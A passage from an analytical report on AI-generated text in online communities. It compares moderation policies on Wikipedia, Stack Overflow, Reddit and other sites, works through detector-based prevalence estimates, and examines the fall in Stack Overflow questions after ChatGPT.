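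A mistaken label is unpleasant, but the post stays up, so the forum can rely on a detector more safely than Stack Overflow could when a flag led to a suspension. Authors can also see the label while drafting, so honest writers can object before anyone else sees it. However, anyone who wants to hide AI text can keep rewording it until the label disappears.

Even a small forum can automate part of this work. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run forums, one operator describes using GPT-5.5 to scan new members' first posts in important categories. If the model classifies a post as likely AI-written, the software flags it and sends the member a polite explanation with advice on taking part. A moderator can reverse the decision. The operator says the system has been very accurate and has led to fewer arguments, but gives no error rate.

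### Limiting the number of papers

arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review, chose a limit that doesn't require anyone to detect AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more thin papers. From 1 October, each person could submit at most two papers a month. arXiv called this a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

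The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote a paper, so it can't produce a false accusation of AI use. A careful researcher with three finished papers faces the same limit as someone who generated three in an afternoon. The rule also does nothing about large numbers of people who submit one or two papers each. Submissions rose by another 4% in October, to 42,152, *Times Higher Education* reported. That increase shows that very prolific submitters were not the only source of the growth, but one month's figures can't show that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen further without it.

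### How the approaches compare

| Site | Who decides | Evidence needed | Who does the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Editors, through open discussion | Faulty sources or a pattern of AI use, since style alone can't justify a sanction | Reviewers, or whoever wants to keep the text | Slow checks, and people who conceal AI use |
| Stack Overflow | Moderators and the company | One strong indicator or several weaker ones, all secret | Mostly volunteer moderators | Contributors can't see the standard |
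| Individual subreddits | Each subreddit's moderators | Whatever those moderators find convincing | The same moderators | Uneven rules, and bans on real people |
| Reddit as a whole | The company | Signs that an account is automated | Company software and the suspected user | A real person can still paste AI text |
| Hacker News | The site's moderators | Moderators' judgment | Moderators and readers | Users accuse one another |
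| LessWrong | The site's moderators | A detector and human review | Authors label, moderators check | Disputes over heavy editing |
| EA Forum | The site's moderators | A detector's score | Software, and authors who dispute a label | Authors can reword text until it passes |
| arXiv | arXiv itself | A count of papers | Software and submitters | Many people can each submit a little |

A site should require stronger evidence for harsher penalties. A detector that is wrong once in a few hundred posts may be good enough for a label that an author can contest, but not for an automatic suspension. Stack Overflow's dispute became so bitter partly because the choices were extreme. Moderators had been issuing month-long suspensions, and the company responded by forbidding them from acting on almost any evidence.

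It also matters whether the people who set the rules have to do the checking. The company that runs Stack Overflow could change the policy in a day, but it couldn't clear the queues when the moderators stopped work. On Reddit, subreddit moderators can write almost any rule about AI text, but only the company can see most of the technical evidence that an account is a bot.

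## Estimating how much AI text remains

Moderators know how much AI text they catch, but not how much they miss. To estimate the total, researchers usually run a detector on a sample of texts. They then have to adjust the share it flags, because every detector flags some human writing and misses some AI writing.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

With prevalence *π*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the flagged share *q* is the sum of the correct flags and the wrong ones:

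*q* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*).

Solving this for *π* gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is usually written with specificity, the share of human texts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, which equals 1 − *f*:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 12% of a collection. The estimated prevalence is 0.11 / 0.79, or about 13.9%. In a collection of 10,000 texts, about 1,392 would be AI-generated. The detector would catch 1,114 of those and wrongly flag 86 human texts, for a total of 1,200 flags.

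This detector's false positives and false negatives cancel out when about 4.8% of the texts are AI-generated. The flagged share is too high below that level and too low above it. If a detector flags a smaller share of texts than its false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which is best read as no evidence of AI text.

This estimate depends on the detector's error rates. If its sensitivity were 60%, the same 12% would mean a prevalence of 18.6%. If its false positive rate were 4.5%, as it was for Pangram's open model on old English-language web pages, the prevalence would be 9.9%. Researchers can measure false positives fairly well by testing a detector on a site's own pages from before ChatGPT. They have no equivalent test for sensitivity, because nobody has a labelled sample of the AI text that people posted. Each new model may also be easier or harder to detect than the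 last.

### New Wikipedia articles

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff made the first estimate for Wikipedia in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on recent articles, after setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of the English articles created in August 2024.

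The researchers called their figures lower bounds. But if 5% of articles are flagged, the lower bound is nearer 4%, since about one percentage point could be false positives. Adjusting for both false positives and missed articles gives an estimate of 5.1% if the detector catches 80% of AI-written articles, and 6.8% if it catches 60%. The flagged shares were lower for German, French and Italian articles, but that may partly reflect weaker detection outside English.

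The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their authors or took one side of a controversy. Reviewers would have wanted to remove many such articles regardless of who wrote them.

A later estimate, made with another detector, Pangram, put AI text at about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026, much higher than the 2024 figure. The comparison is loose because the detectors differ and the later figures include drafts, many of which never become articles. False positives probably explain little of the increase, because Pangram flagged none of Wiki Education's student work from before ChatGPT.

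English Wikipedia's ban may not explain the drop in early 2026, because editors only adopted it on 20 March. Their narrower rules date from 2025, and flags were also already falling among Wiki Education's students.

The drop could even come from the detector missing more AI text. If Pangram caught 97% of AI text in late 2025, a flagged share of 20% would mean a prevalence of 20.6%. If newer models or tools that disguise AI text then cut its sensitivity to 75%, the same prevalence would produce a flagged share of 15.5%. There is no evidence that sensitivity fell that far, but the flagged shares alone can't rule it out. A better test of the ban would compare language editions that adopted a ban with similar editions that didn't, and would test the detector on text from current models in each language.

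### Submitted text and surviving text

The estimate also depends on when researchers collect their sample. Suppose people create 1,000 new pages, of which 200 are AI-generated, and reviewers then delete 60% of the AI pages and 20% of the human ones. That leaves 80 AI pages and 640 human pages. Researchers would find that 20% of the pages were AI-generated if they collected them before the deletions, but 11% if they collected them afterwards.

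The figure for submitted AI text measures the reviewers' workload, while the figure for surviving AI text is closer to what readers and AI developers get. Faster deletion lowers the surviving figure even if submissions don't change, so a fall in it doesn't show that contributors have stopped using chatbots. The later Wikipedia estimate counts drafts as well as articles, which brings it closer to a measure of submitted text.

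The AI text that survives also differs from the text that reviewers remove, because reviewers catch the obvious cases first. Ellia Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup told *IEEE Spectrum* in an interview published on 21 October 2026 that AI-written text may cite a real source but describe it wrongly. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports the interview and gives an example from the WikiProject's page. An AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French sources that existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. If the surviving passages are like this one, the share of AI text can fall while what remains becomes harder to find.

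### The open web

The most thorough correction so far comes from a study of the open web. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of text.

The researchers ran Pangram's open model on every page and Binoculars on the pages containing English. They measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, and sensitivity on collections of texts known to involve AI. They left out one collection whose training portion Pangram's developers had used for the open model. Excluding it lowered the model's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Including it would have led them to underestimate prevalence by about 20%.

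A statistical model then served the same purpose as the formula above, using different error rates for different kinds of page. It let those rates change once after 2021 and weighted the results to represent all eligible pages in each snapshot. For August 2026, it estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

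| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| On the most central domains | 11.6% |
| On the least central domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A domain is central if many other well-linked domains link to it. The least central tier is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain barely changes the gap between the most and least central tiers (11.1% against 26.7%), so the mix of pages doesn't explain it. The two least central of the six tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021.

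The credible interval probably understates the real uncertainty. For snapshots after 2021, the model can separate a change in a detector's sensitivity from a change in prevalence only through an assumption about how far sensitivity is likely to have moved. Binoculars, the second detector, adds little because in the fitted model it was hardly better than chance at separating AI pages from human ones. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the other detector, Pangram's open model.

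The non-English estimate of 17.0% is the least reliable because it depends on the open model's 36.3% sensitivity, which was measured on older AI texts. If the detector catches half of today's non-English AI text, the estimate should be nearer 12%.

The 11.6% figure is also an average across the most central tier, so it can't be quoted as the rate for Wikipedia. The tier includes Wikimedia's domains along with WordPress.org, Wix, Yahoo, the European Union and hundreds of others, and the study gives no separate figure for each. If Wikimedia supplied a tenth of the tier's pages, for example, the average would be 11.6% whether AI text appeared in none of Wikimedia's pages and 12.9% of the others, or in half of Wikimedia's pages and 7.3% of the others. The low figure for central domains is mildly encouraging for well-known sites, but it doesn't show whether Wikipedia's rules work.

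### New pages and old pages

Some much higher figures for the web cover only new text. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, sampled 55,400 English articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026 and ran them through three detectors. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

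The AI-generated share of all text can keep rising even when the share of new text is steady. If an archive is 20% AI-generated, and each year new pages, half of them AI-generated, replace a tenth of it, the AI-generated share rises to 23% after one year. The plateau Graphite found is therefore compatible with the continuing rise Visokay and colleagues found. The faster growth since 2025 is harder to explain this way, though it could come from edits to old pages, or from shop and business pages that Graphite left out.

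Wikipedia has a very large number of old articles. If the English edition gains 180,000 articles a year and 15% of them contain AI text, one year's additions would put AI text in only about 0.4% of all its articles. The true figure could be higher, because people also paste generated paragraphs into old articles, which estimates based on new articles miss.

Even studies of all existing pages disagree. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages as of July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Both used Common Crawl and Pangram's open model. Missed AI text can't explain the gap, because if the model detects 72.5% of AI text, correcting for what it missed would raise Pew's figure to 14% at most. The most likely reason is that Visokay and colleagues count pages that a model only edited, while Pew appears to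 use a stricter cut-off.

### Reddit

None of these web estimates covers Reddit's posts and comments. Visokay and colleagues say their results don't apply to social platforms, many of which block crawlers, and short comments are too hard to classify.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked for AI-written text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024, using Fast-DetectGPT, a detector based on how predictable the wording is. To avoid false positives, the study set a very high detection threshold and only considered texts of at least 250 tokens. The length minimum left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments, so the results don't cover about three-quarters of them.

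The researchers describe AI text as marginal on Reddit overall, with large differences between communities. The flagged share of long comments peaked at 6.3% on r/askscience in July 2023, but never rose above 1.3% on r/politics. A small fraction of users often posted most of the flagged text. The highest peak for comments was 8.5%, on r/teenagers in February 2023. The researchers call that community's users early adopters because its rate was high in every period studied. But those periods began in January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so some of these flags may well be false positives.

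*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) also supports a low figure for those years. Its detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit texts from January to November 2022. That is below the detector's 1.70% false positive rate on Reddit, so it amounts to no detectable AI text. The flagged share rose after ChatGPT's release but stayed lower than on the blogging site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora through July 2024.

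*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares informational communities, where people ask for information, with other communities. By one detector's estimate, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in the informational communities relative to the others, while a second detector showed essentially no difference. This is some evidence that chatbots haven't taken over the answers there. But the comparison would miss any increase that was equally large in both groups, and the first detector could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's comments. Reddit could have much more AI text in late 2026 than these studies suggest, and there is no good way to tell from them.

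### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow still lacks a sound site-wide estimate of how much AI text remains, and the best evidence covers the wider Stack Exchange network. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks words that language models overuse, such as "ensure", "essential" and "furthermore". In 2023 their frequency rose about 14% above trend across 170 sites. It rose 29% on the third of sites where people had edited answers least often before ChatGPT, and didn't change on the third where they had edited most often.

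The share of AI answers implied by a 14% rise in these words depends on how much more often AI answers use them. If they use them three times as often as human answers of the same length, a 7% share would be enough to produce the rise. At ten times as often, 1.6% would be enough. Some of the rise may also come from people who picked up the words from chatbots. The study doesn't establish whether contributors to the heavily edited sites used models less or whether editing removed the telltale words, and it recommends reporting estimates site by site.

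Bans seem to reduce AI text somewhat. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) counts an answer as AI-generated if a detector puts the likelihood above 90%. Such answers kept appearing on Stack Exchange sites with a ban, but made up a significantly smaller share than on sites without one. Public copies of the archive leave out deleted answers, so a lower share in those copies could mean that people posted less AI text, that moderators removed more of it, or both.

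Some AI answers got past Stack Overflow's moderators. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) introduced a detector built for the site and passed its findings to the moderators, who then removed answers they suspected ChatGPT had written. To estimate how many AI answers remain, researchers would need to run the detector on a random sample of answers and measure how many AI-written ones it misses.

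## Measuring whether people contribute less

The share of AI text on a site rises when people post more of it, but also when they write less themselves. For example, 100 AI-generated answers a month make up 1% of 10,000 answers but 10% of 1,000. Interpreting an estimate of this share therefore requires knowing how much people still contribute. On Stack Overflow, the number of new questions has fallen by more than 99% from its peak.

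### Counting Stack Overflow's questions

People asked about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. People asked about 109,000 questions that month and 969 in September 2026. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes these figures from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. By 24 October, the latest date covered, people had asked 808 questions that month. At that pace, the total for October would be about 1,040.

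Other sources give different numbers for the same months. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the results of a similar query in August 2026, and Pang and colleagues used an older set of statistics.

| Month | Pang and colleagues | PPC Land | Cornelißen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | – | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 108,563 | – | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
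| December 2025 | – | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | – | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | – | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| September 2026 | – | – | 969 |

Deletions probably explain much of this. The Data Explorer counts only questions that still exist, and moderators and authors keep deleting questions long after the month ends. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 in early August, 1,304 in mid-August according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), and 1,175 in late October. The count for December 2024 is now about 30% lower than the one Pang and colleagues used. September's count of 969 will probably shrink as well. The older months have already lost most of the questions they will lose, so comparing a recent month with 2014 slightly understates the fall.

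Deletions can't explain why Cornelißen's counts for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher than PPC Land's earlier ones. Moderators sometimes restore questions, but 629 for a single month seems a lot, so the two queries may have differed in some other way. Questions rose by 34% between June and July 2026 in PPC Land's figures but fell by 31% in Cornelißen's, so a change from one month to the next means very little at this level.

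The figure of about 300 questions that some people have quoted for early 2026 is almost certainly not a full month's total. January's total was 2,910, or about 94 a day. The widely shared query dates from 3 January, when three days' questions would have come to about 280. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* avoids this mistake by requesting totals only for complete months.

### The decline before ChatGPT

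Monthly questions on Stack Overflow were falling years before the site had to compete with chatbots. By November 2022, they had fallen 47% from their peak, an average of about 7% a year. Since then, they have fallen by an average of about 71% a year.

The decline was uneven. The number of questions asked each year peaked at 2.18 million in 2016, fell to 1.76 million in 2019, recovered a little during the pandemic and then dropped to 1.34 million in 2022. Between 2020 and 2022 it fell by about 15% a year, twice the long-run average, so anyone who extrapolates from before ChatGPT has to choose which trend to continue.

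Strict moderation is the most common explanation for the early decline. A beginner whose first question is closed as a duplicate within minutes has little reason to ask another. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which ran into an obstacle such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score. That figure includes posts that nobody answered, so it isn't the share that moderators rejected.

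Stack Overflow closed duplicate questions so that a reader with a common problem would find one well-maintained answer instead of twenty poor ones. If that worked, people would have needed to ask fewer questions as the archive grew, because they could find existing answers by searching. Some of the decline before 2022 may therefore reflect success, though nobody has measured how much.

Wu and colleagues describe another cause, a long loss of trust between contributors and the company. After the 2023 strike, some contributors moved to alternative sites such as Codidact and TopAnswers, and others focused on preserving copies of the archive. Interviews and forum messages are good evidence of why committed members were unhappy, but not of how many questions the site lost as a result. Most people who ask a programming question have probably never heard of the company's disputes with its moderators.

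Moderation explains a slow decline better than a collapse, because Stack Overflow was already strict in 2019, when people still asked 1.76 million questions. But moderation and AI probably reinforced each other. In 2019, a programmer who disliked being told off had few equally good places to go, but by 2023 they could get a reply from ChatGPT in seconds, without anyone closing their question. If that programmer stopped posting on Stack Overflow, it would be hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

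### Comparing the site with others

To separate the effect of AI from whatever was happening anyway, researchers mostly use difference-in-differences. Suppose activity falls from 100 to 65 on the affected site and from 100 to 85 on a similar site that AI hasn't affected. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 35% fall to AI. Difference-in-differences assumes that the affected site would otherwise have fallen to 85 too, so the estimated effect is

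65/85 − 1 = −0.235,

or about 24% less activity than expected.

The method depends on the two sites having moved in parallel before the change. If the affected site had already been losing 10% a year relative to the other, its expected level after a year would be 76.5, and the estimated effect would shrink to 15%. Most disagreements about ChatGPT's effect on these communities stem from the choice of comparison group.

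*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two of them, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, were in countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, covered university-level and research mathematics, which early ChatGPT was bad at. The researchers counted weekly posts, both questions and answers, for 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks after.

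They fitted the model

log(posts) = *α* + *λ* + *βT*,

leaving out the error term. Here *α* is a constant for each site, *λ* is a constant for each week, and *T* is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *β* was −0.163, which converts to a 15% fall (1 − e^−0.163). This is an average over six months. The weekly estimates grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% in late April 2023.

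The average is fairly imprecise, since its standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the estimated drop was 10%, and the data didn't clearly rule out no change. Answers must therefore have fallen more than questions in those first months.

The researchers treat the 25% fall as a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs and some mathematicians presumably used it too. Their use would have reduced activity on the comparison sites as well, hiding part of the effect. The argument is reasonable, provided nothing else affected only Stack Overflow that winter. The moderators' ban on AI answers began in the same weeks and kept some people from posting, so it could account for a little of the fall. The strike could not have contributed, because it started after the data ended.

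*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared the number of questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the number in the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly after ChatGPT's release. Other researchers have summarised the result as a fall of over 10% or of roughly 20%, perhaps because the decline grew week by week. The same method found no fall in posts to Reddit forums about the same programming topics.

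Burtch and colleagues also estimated the effect on visits by comparing Stack Overflow with a weighted mix of other popular websites whose traffic had closely tracked its own before the release. Relative to that mix, Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%. Pang and colleagues mention a claim of a much larger drop circulating at the time, that traffic had halved, which the company rejected as inaccurate in August 2023.

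These studies used quite different comparisons, and each found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow within months. The size of the decline is less certain. Xue and colleagues published a 2023 conference paper estimating a 2.6% decline on the site, but their 2026 journal version put the average decline at 14%.

### What the method finds when nothing has happened

The most careful test of these methods is *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, in which Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki compared 26 advice communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. Hobby communities serve as the comparison because a chatbot can answer requests for advice but is a poor substitute for showing other people something you have made. To control for seasonal changes, they compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same six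 months a year later.

Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The increase could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

Ibrahim and Zaki then reran the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. The average result was close to zero for the advice communities, but for six "curiosity" communities, including r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, the average was a fall of about 18% a year. After ChatGPT's release, posts in those six communities fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby ones (*p* = 0.002). Without the results from earlier dates, this would have looked like a large effect of AI.

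The Stack Overflow studies may have the same problem. Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing the site with other websites doesn't rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow, and that comparing it with itself a year earlier doesn't control for a long-running trend. The second objection seems a little too strong for Burtch and colleagues' design, because a steady decline in both years would mostly cancel out, though one that was already speeding up would not. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed for different trends on each site and also tried a longer period starting in 2019, and their result held. A long-running trend is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect on Stack Overflow, but it may explain part of it.

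Steady post counts on Reddit could also hide a decline in human posts if AI-written posts replaced them. The smallest decline previously reported for Reddit was 8.3%. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated that to hide a decline of that size, the AI-written share of posts would have to rise 5.1 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. Using a detector, they estimated the actual difference at 2 to 3 points. The uncertainty range extends above 5.1 points for models that are harder to detect, so a modest hidden decline remains possible.

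### How much of the later collapse AI caused

Good causal estimates stop in 2023. By then, better models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites used for comparison could no longer serve as controls. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore did not extend their analysis, although they observed that weekly posts on Stack Overflow had halved from 60,000 in May 2022 to 30,000 in May 2024.

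The later falls are so large that even a rough calculation is informative. If, without AI, Stack Overflow had lost 30% of its questions each year after November 2022, twice the rate of the previous two years, it would have received about 28,000 questions in September 2026. It actually received 97% fewer. Unless other causes produced an extraordinary collapse, AI is responsible for most of the loss.

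The timing also fits an AI explanation. PPC Land's annual totals fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. A dispute that ended in August 2023 would probably have done most of its damage early, but the annual percentage decline grew as models became better at programming and were built into the tools programmers use to write code.

Poleg cautions that the strike and the changes in AI policy also disrupted the site, so the fall can't be put down to AI alone. A decline like this also reinforces itself, because when fewer people answer, questions wait longer for a reply and the next person has more reason to ask a chatbot. AI may have started that process without directly replacing every lost question.

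### Which questions disappeared

Losing duplicate questions would matter less than losing new ones, but duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate cited by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Losing all of them would barely change the totals. Many other questions were easy without being exact duplicates, so a better test is whether the remaining questions changed.

Votes suggest that the quality of Stack Overflow posts hardly changed at first after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at each post's score five weeks after publication. The share of questions with a negative score stayed flat, the share with a positive score rose slightly for a while, and the pattern for answers didn't change. If people had mainly taken their bad questions to ChatGPT, the negative share should have fallen. Votes per post were also stable, so the total number of votes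 on new posts must have fallen roughly in proportion to the number of posts.

Burtch and colleagues found that questions became more complex, which they measured by how often people used words of six or more letters. This measure is crude because it counts long words whether or not they are technical. "Segmentation fault" and "please help urgently" both score high, though the second doesn't describe a technical problem.

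The subject of a question made a clearer difference. Both studies found the largest falls for widely used tools such as Python, which a model would have seen a lot of text about in training. Across 69 programming languages and tools, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that those with more projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, tended to lose more activity (a correlation of −0.45). Burtch and colleagues found smaller effects for topics such as Docker and Amazon Web Services, where the answer often depends on how a particular company sets up its systems.

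Those differences date from the first few months and have probably become much less important. The remaining questions may well be harder on average, but there are far fewer of them. If only 10% of the questions in November 2022 were hard, or about 10,900, the number of hard questions would have fallen by 91% by September 2026 even if every question that month was hard. It could have avoided falling only if fewer than 1% of the 2022 questions were hard. Stack Overflow has therefore almost certainly lost most of its hard questions along with the easy ones. Some of them may now go to GitHub or a private chat, and others may no longer need a human answer.

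### Whether the experts left

The first studies seem to disagree about who stopped contributing. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions were older on average after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many posts the author had already written, using the three comparison sites for which they had that information.

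| Author's previous posts | Estimated fall in posts |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

Differences in method help reconcile the results. Someone who joined two months ago and has posted three times counts as new by account age but not by number of posts. Burtch and colleagues also looked only at people asking questions, while the figures in the table include answers. Among the more experienced groups, answers fell more than questions, and experts' answers are the hardest contributions for a site like this to replace.

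Weaker evidence also suggests that people post fewer answers. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release than before it, and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer. These figures only compare the two periods, so they include the decline that began before ChatGPT. Recent questions may also have had less time to get an accepted answer.

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Ching found that higher-reputation users left at an accelerating rate once generative AI became widely available, according to Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar*. Ching attributes this to "signal compression", MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. A good answer used to show other programmers that its author was an expert. If a beginner with a chatbot can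 write a similar-looking answer, the expert gets less recognition for the same work and has less reason to do it.

That is plausible, since reputation is the only reward most contributors receive. But experts would also leave if there were fewer questions for them to answer. Someone who answered one in every thousand questions would have written 109 answers in November 2022 and one in September 2026, without any loss of motivation. A rising departure rate fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could compare topics where the number of questions fell equally, and check whether experts left sooner where AI answers had become common than where they were rare.

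Reports also conflict on whether quality suffered. *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* (Amir, 2026) covers the departure of experts, and Wu and colleagues cite Li and Kim's finding that answer quality fell, particularly among heavy users. Votes in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data showed no such decline up to mid-2023. Quality may have worsened later, or readers may keep giving typical answers the same score even as answers get worse overall.

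Counts of answers also overstate what people write, because some contributors use AI despite the ban. A University of Florida article on research by Liangfei Qiu and Guohou Shan reports that users who generated answers with AI posted almost 17% more answers a day than those who didn't. The researchers also found that relying too heavily on AI could reduce participation, because checking and refining its output takes effort.

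### Stack Overflow's reply

The figure of fewer than 1,000 questions a month reached the front page of Hacker News on 28 October 2026. Stack Overflow replied the next day that reports of its death were "exaggerated". Its senior vice president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argued that people were confusing a change in how programmers reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. The archive still helps to train models and improve AI assistants, and the company now sells products to businesses as well as running the public site.

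The reply cites the company's 2026 survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to check AI-generated answers. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and conducted 11 interviews, and similarly found that participants used AI for convenience but still went to communities for questions that were complex or ambiguous, or where trust mattered.

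People may prefer human answers to hard questions and still ask very few hard questions. The survey results describe how respondents divide their questions between AI and people, so they are compatible with a 99% fall in the total number of questions. Neither sample is representative. Pang and colleagues recruited partly through Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and Stack Overflow's surveys tend to reach people who are still attached to the site. About three-quarters of respondents to its 2023 survey had contributed at least once. Responses fell from 89,184 that year to 30,903 in 2026, although changes in the survey's length and promotion may explain some of the fall.

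The company is right that the archive still exists and that a business can survive the decline of its public forum. But the company doesn't dispute the monthly counts, and the archive can't contain the solution to a problem that first appeared last month. When a programmer solves that problem in a private chat, nobody else can find the answer, correct it, or add two years later that it no longer works, and future models may not have access to it either.

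### Why reading, asking, answering and editing can diverge

AI answers most directly replace asking, because a programmer who gets a solution from a model doesn't post the question on the site. Answering then falls because there are fewer questions. Reading depends on the whole archive, so it can stay steady for years after new questions have mostly stopped, or fall while the archive is still growing.

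Search engines can reduce how much people read a site even when the site itself hasn't changed. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above the search results, cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared. The model may have learned from a page that the reader never opens. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mention an older name for this problem, the "paradox of re-use". Wikipedia's text made Google's results more useful, which gave people less reason to visit Wikipedia.

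Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, PPC Land reports, while total visits rose because crawler traffic grew by more than human traffic fell. The 2025 figure depends on distinguishing people from software. If the Wikimedia Foundation gets better at recognising crawlers, its count of human visits can fall even if no readers leave.

The effect on editors is much less clear. Editing an article doesn't require anyone to ask a question first, and only a tiny share of readers ever edit. English Wikipedia has about 30,000 regular editors, but that count doesn't show whether the number is rising or falling. Ibrahim and Zaki describe a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues as finding "bounded effects" on contributions, and Wu and colleagues cite early evidence of declines for some types of article. Nothing suggests a collapse like Stack Overflow's. An 8% loss of readers could still eventually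 make it harder to replace regular editors who retire, because most editors start out as readers who notice a mistake.

Reddit's daily user count has stopped growing, but it includes people who only read. Posting has held up better than early predictions implied. Ibrahim and Zaki found that in 2024 and 2025, advice communities had 24% more posts, relative to hobby communities, than in the two years before ChatGPT. They don't attribute the increase to AI, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews in the same period, and some of the posts may be machine-written.

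They also cite an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that AI Overviews increased comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts. More people may have arrived through search and replied to existing discussions without starting their own.

Reddit probably kept users who ask questions partly because many of them want more than a correct answer. Burtch and colleagues credit the stronger social ties in its programming forums, where people also swap opinions and complain about work. Stack Overflow kept such conversation out to make its answers easier to find. That made the archive more useful to readers, but it probably also made it easier for people to ask a chatbot instead.

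## Controlling who may train on the archive

A site that gets few new questions still holds years of old ones, which AI developers may want. Its operator can leave the archive open, charge for convenient access, block crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), restrict bulk downloads or sue. Most operators combine several of these. Whatever the operator chooses, developers keep the copies they already have, and models already trained on the text do not change.

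### What an open archive costs

The simplest way to keep an archive open is to publish a dump, a single file containing all the text. Wikimedia does this for Wikipedia. Anyone, including a student or a competitor, can download the file, and one download replaces millions of requests for individual pages.

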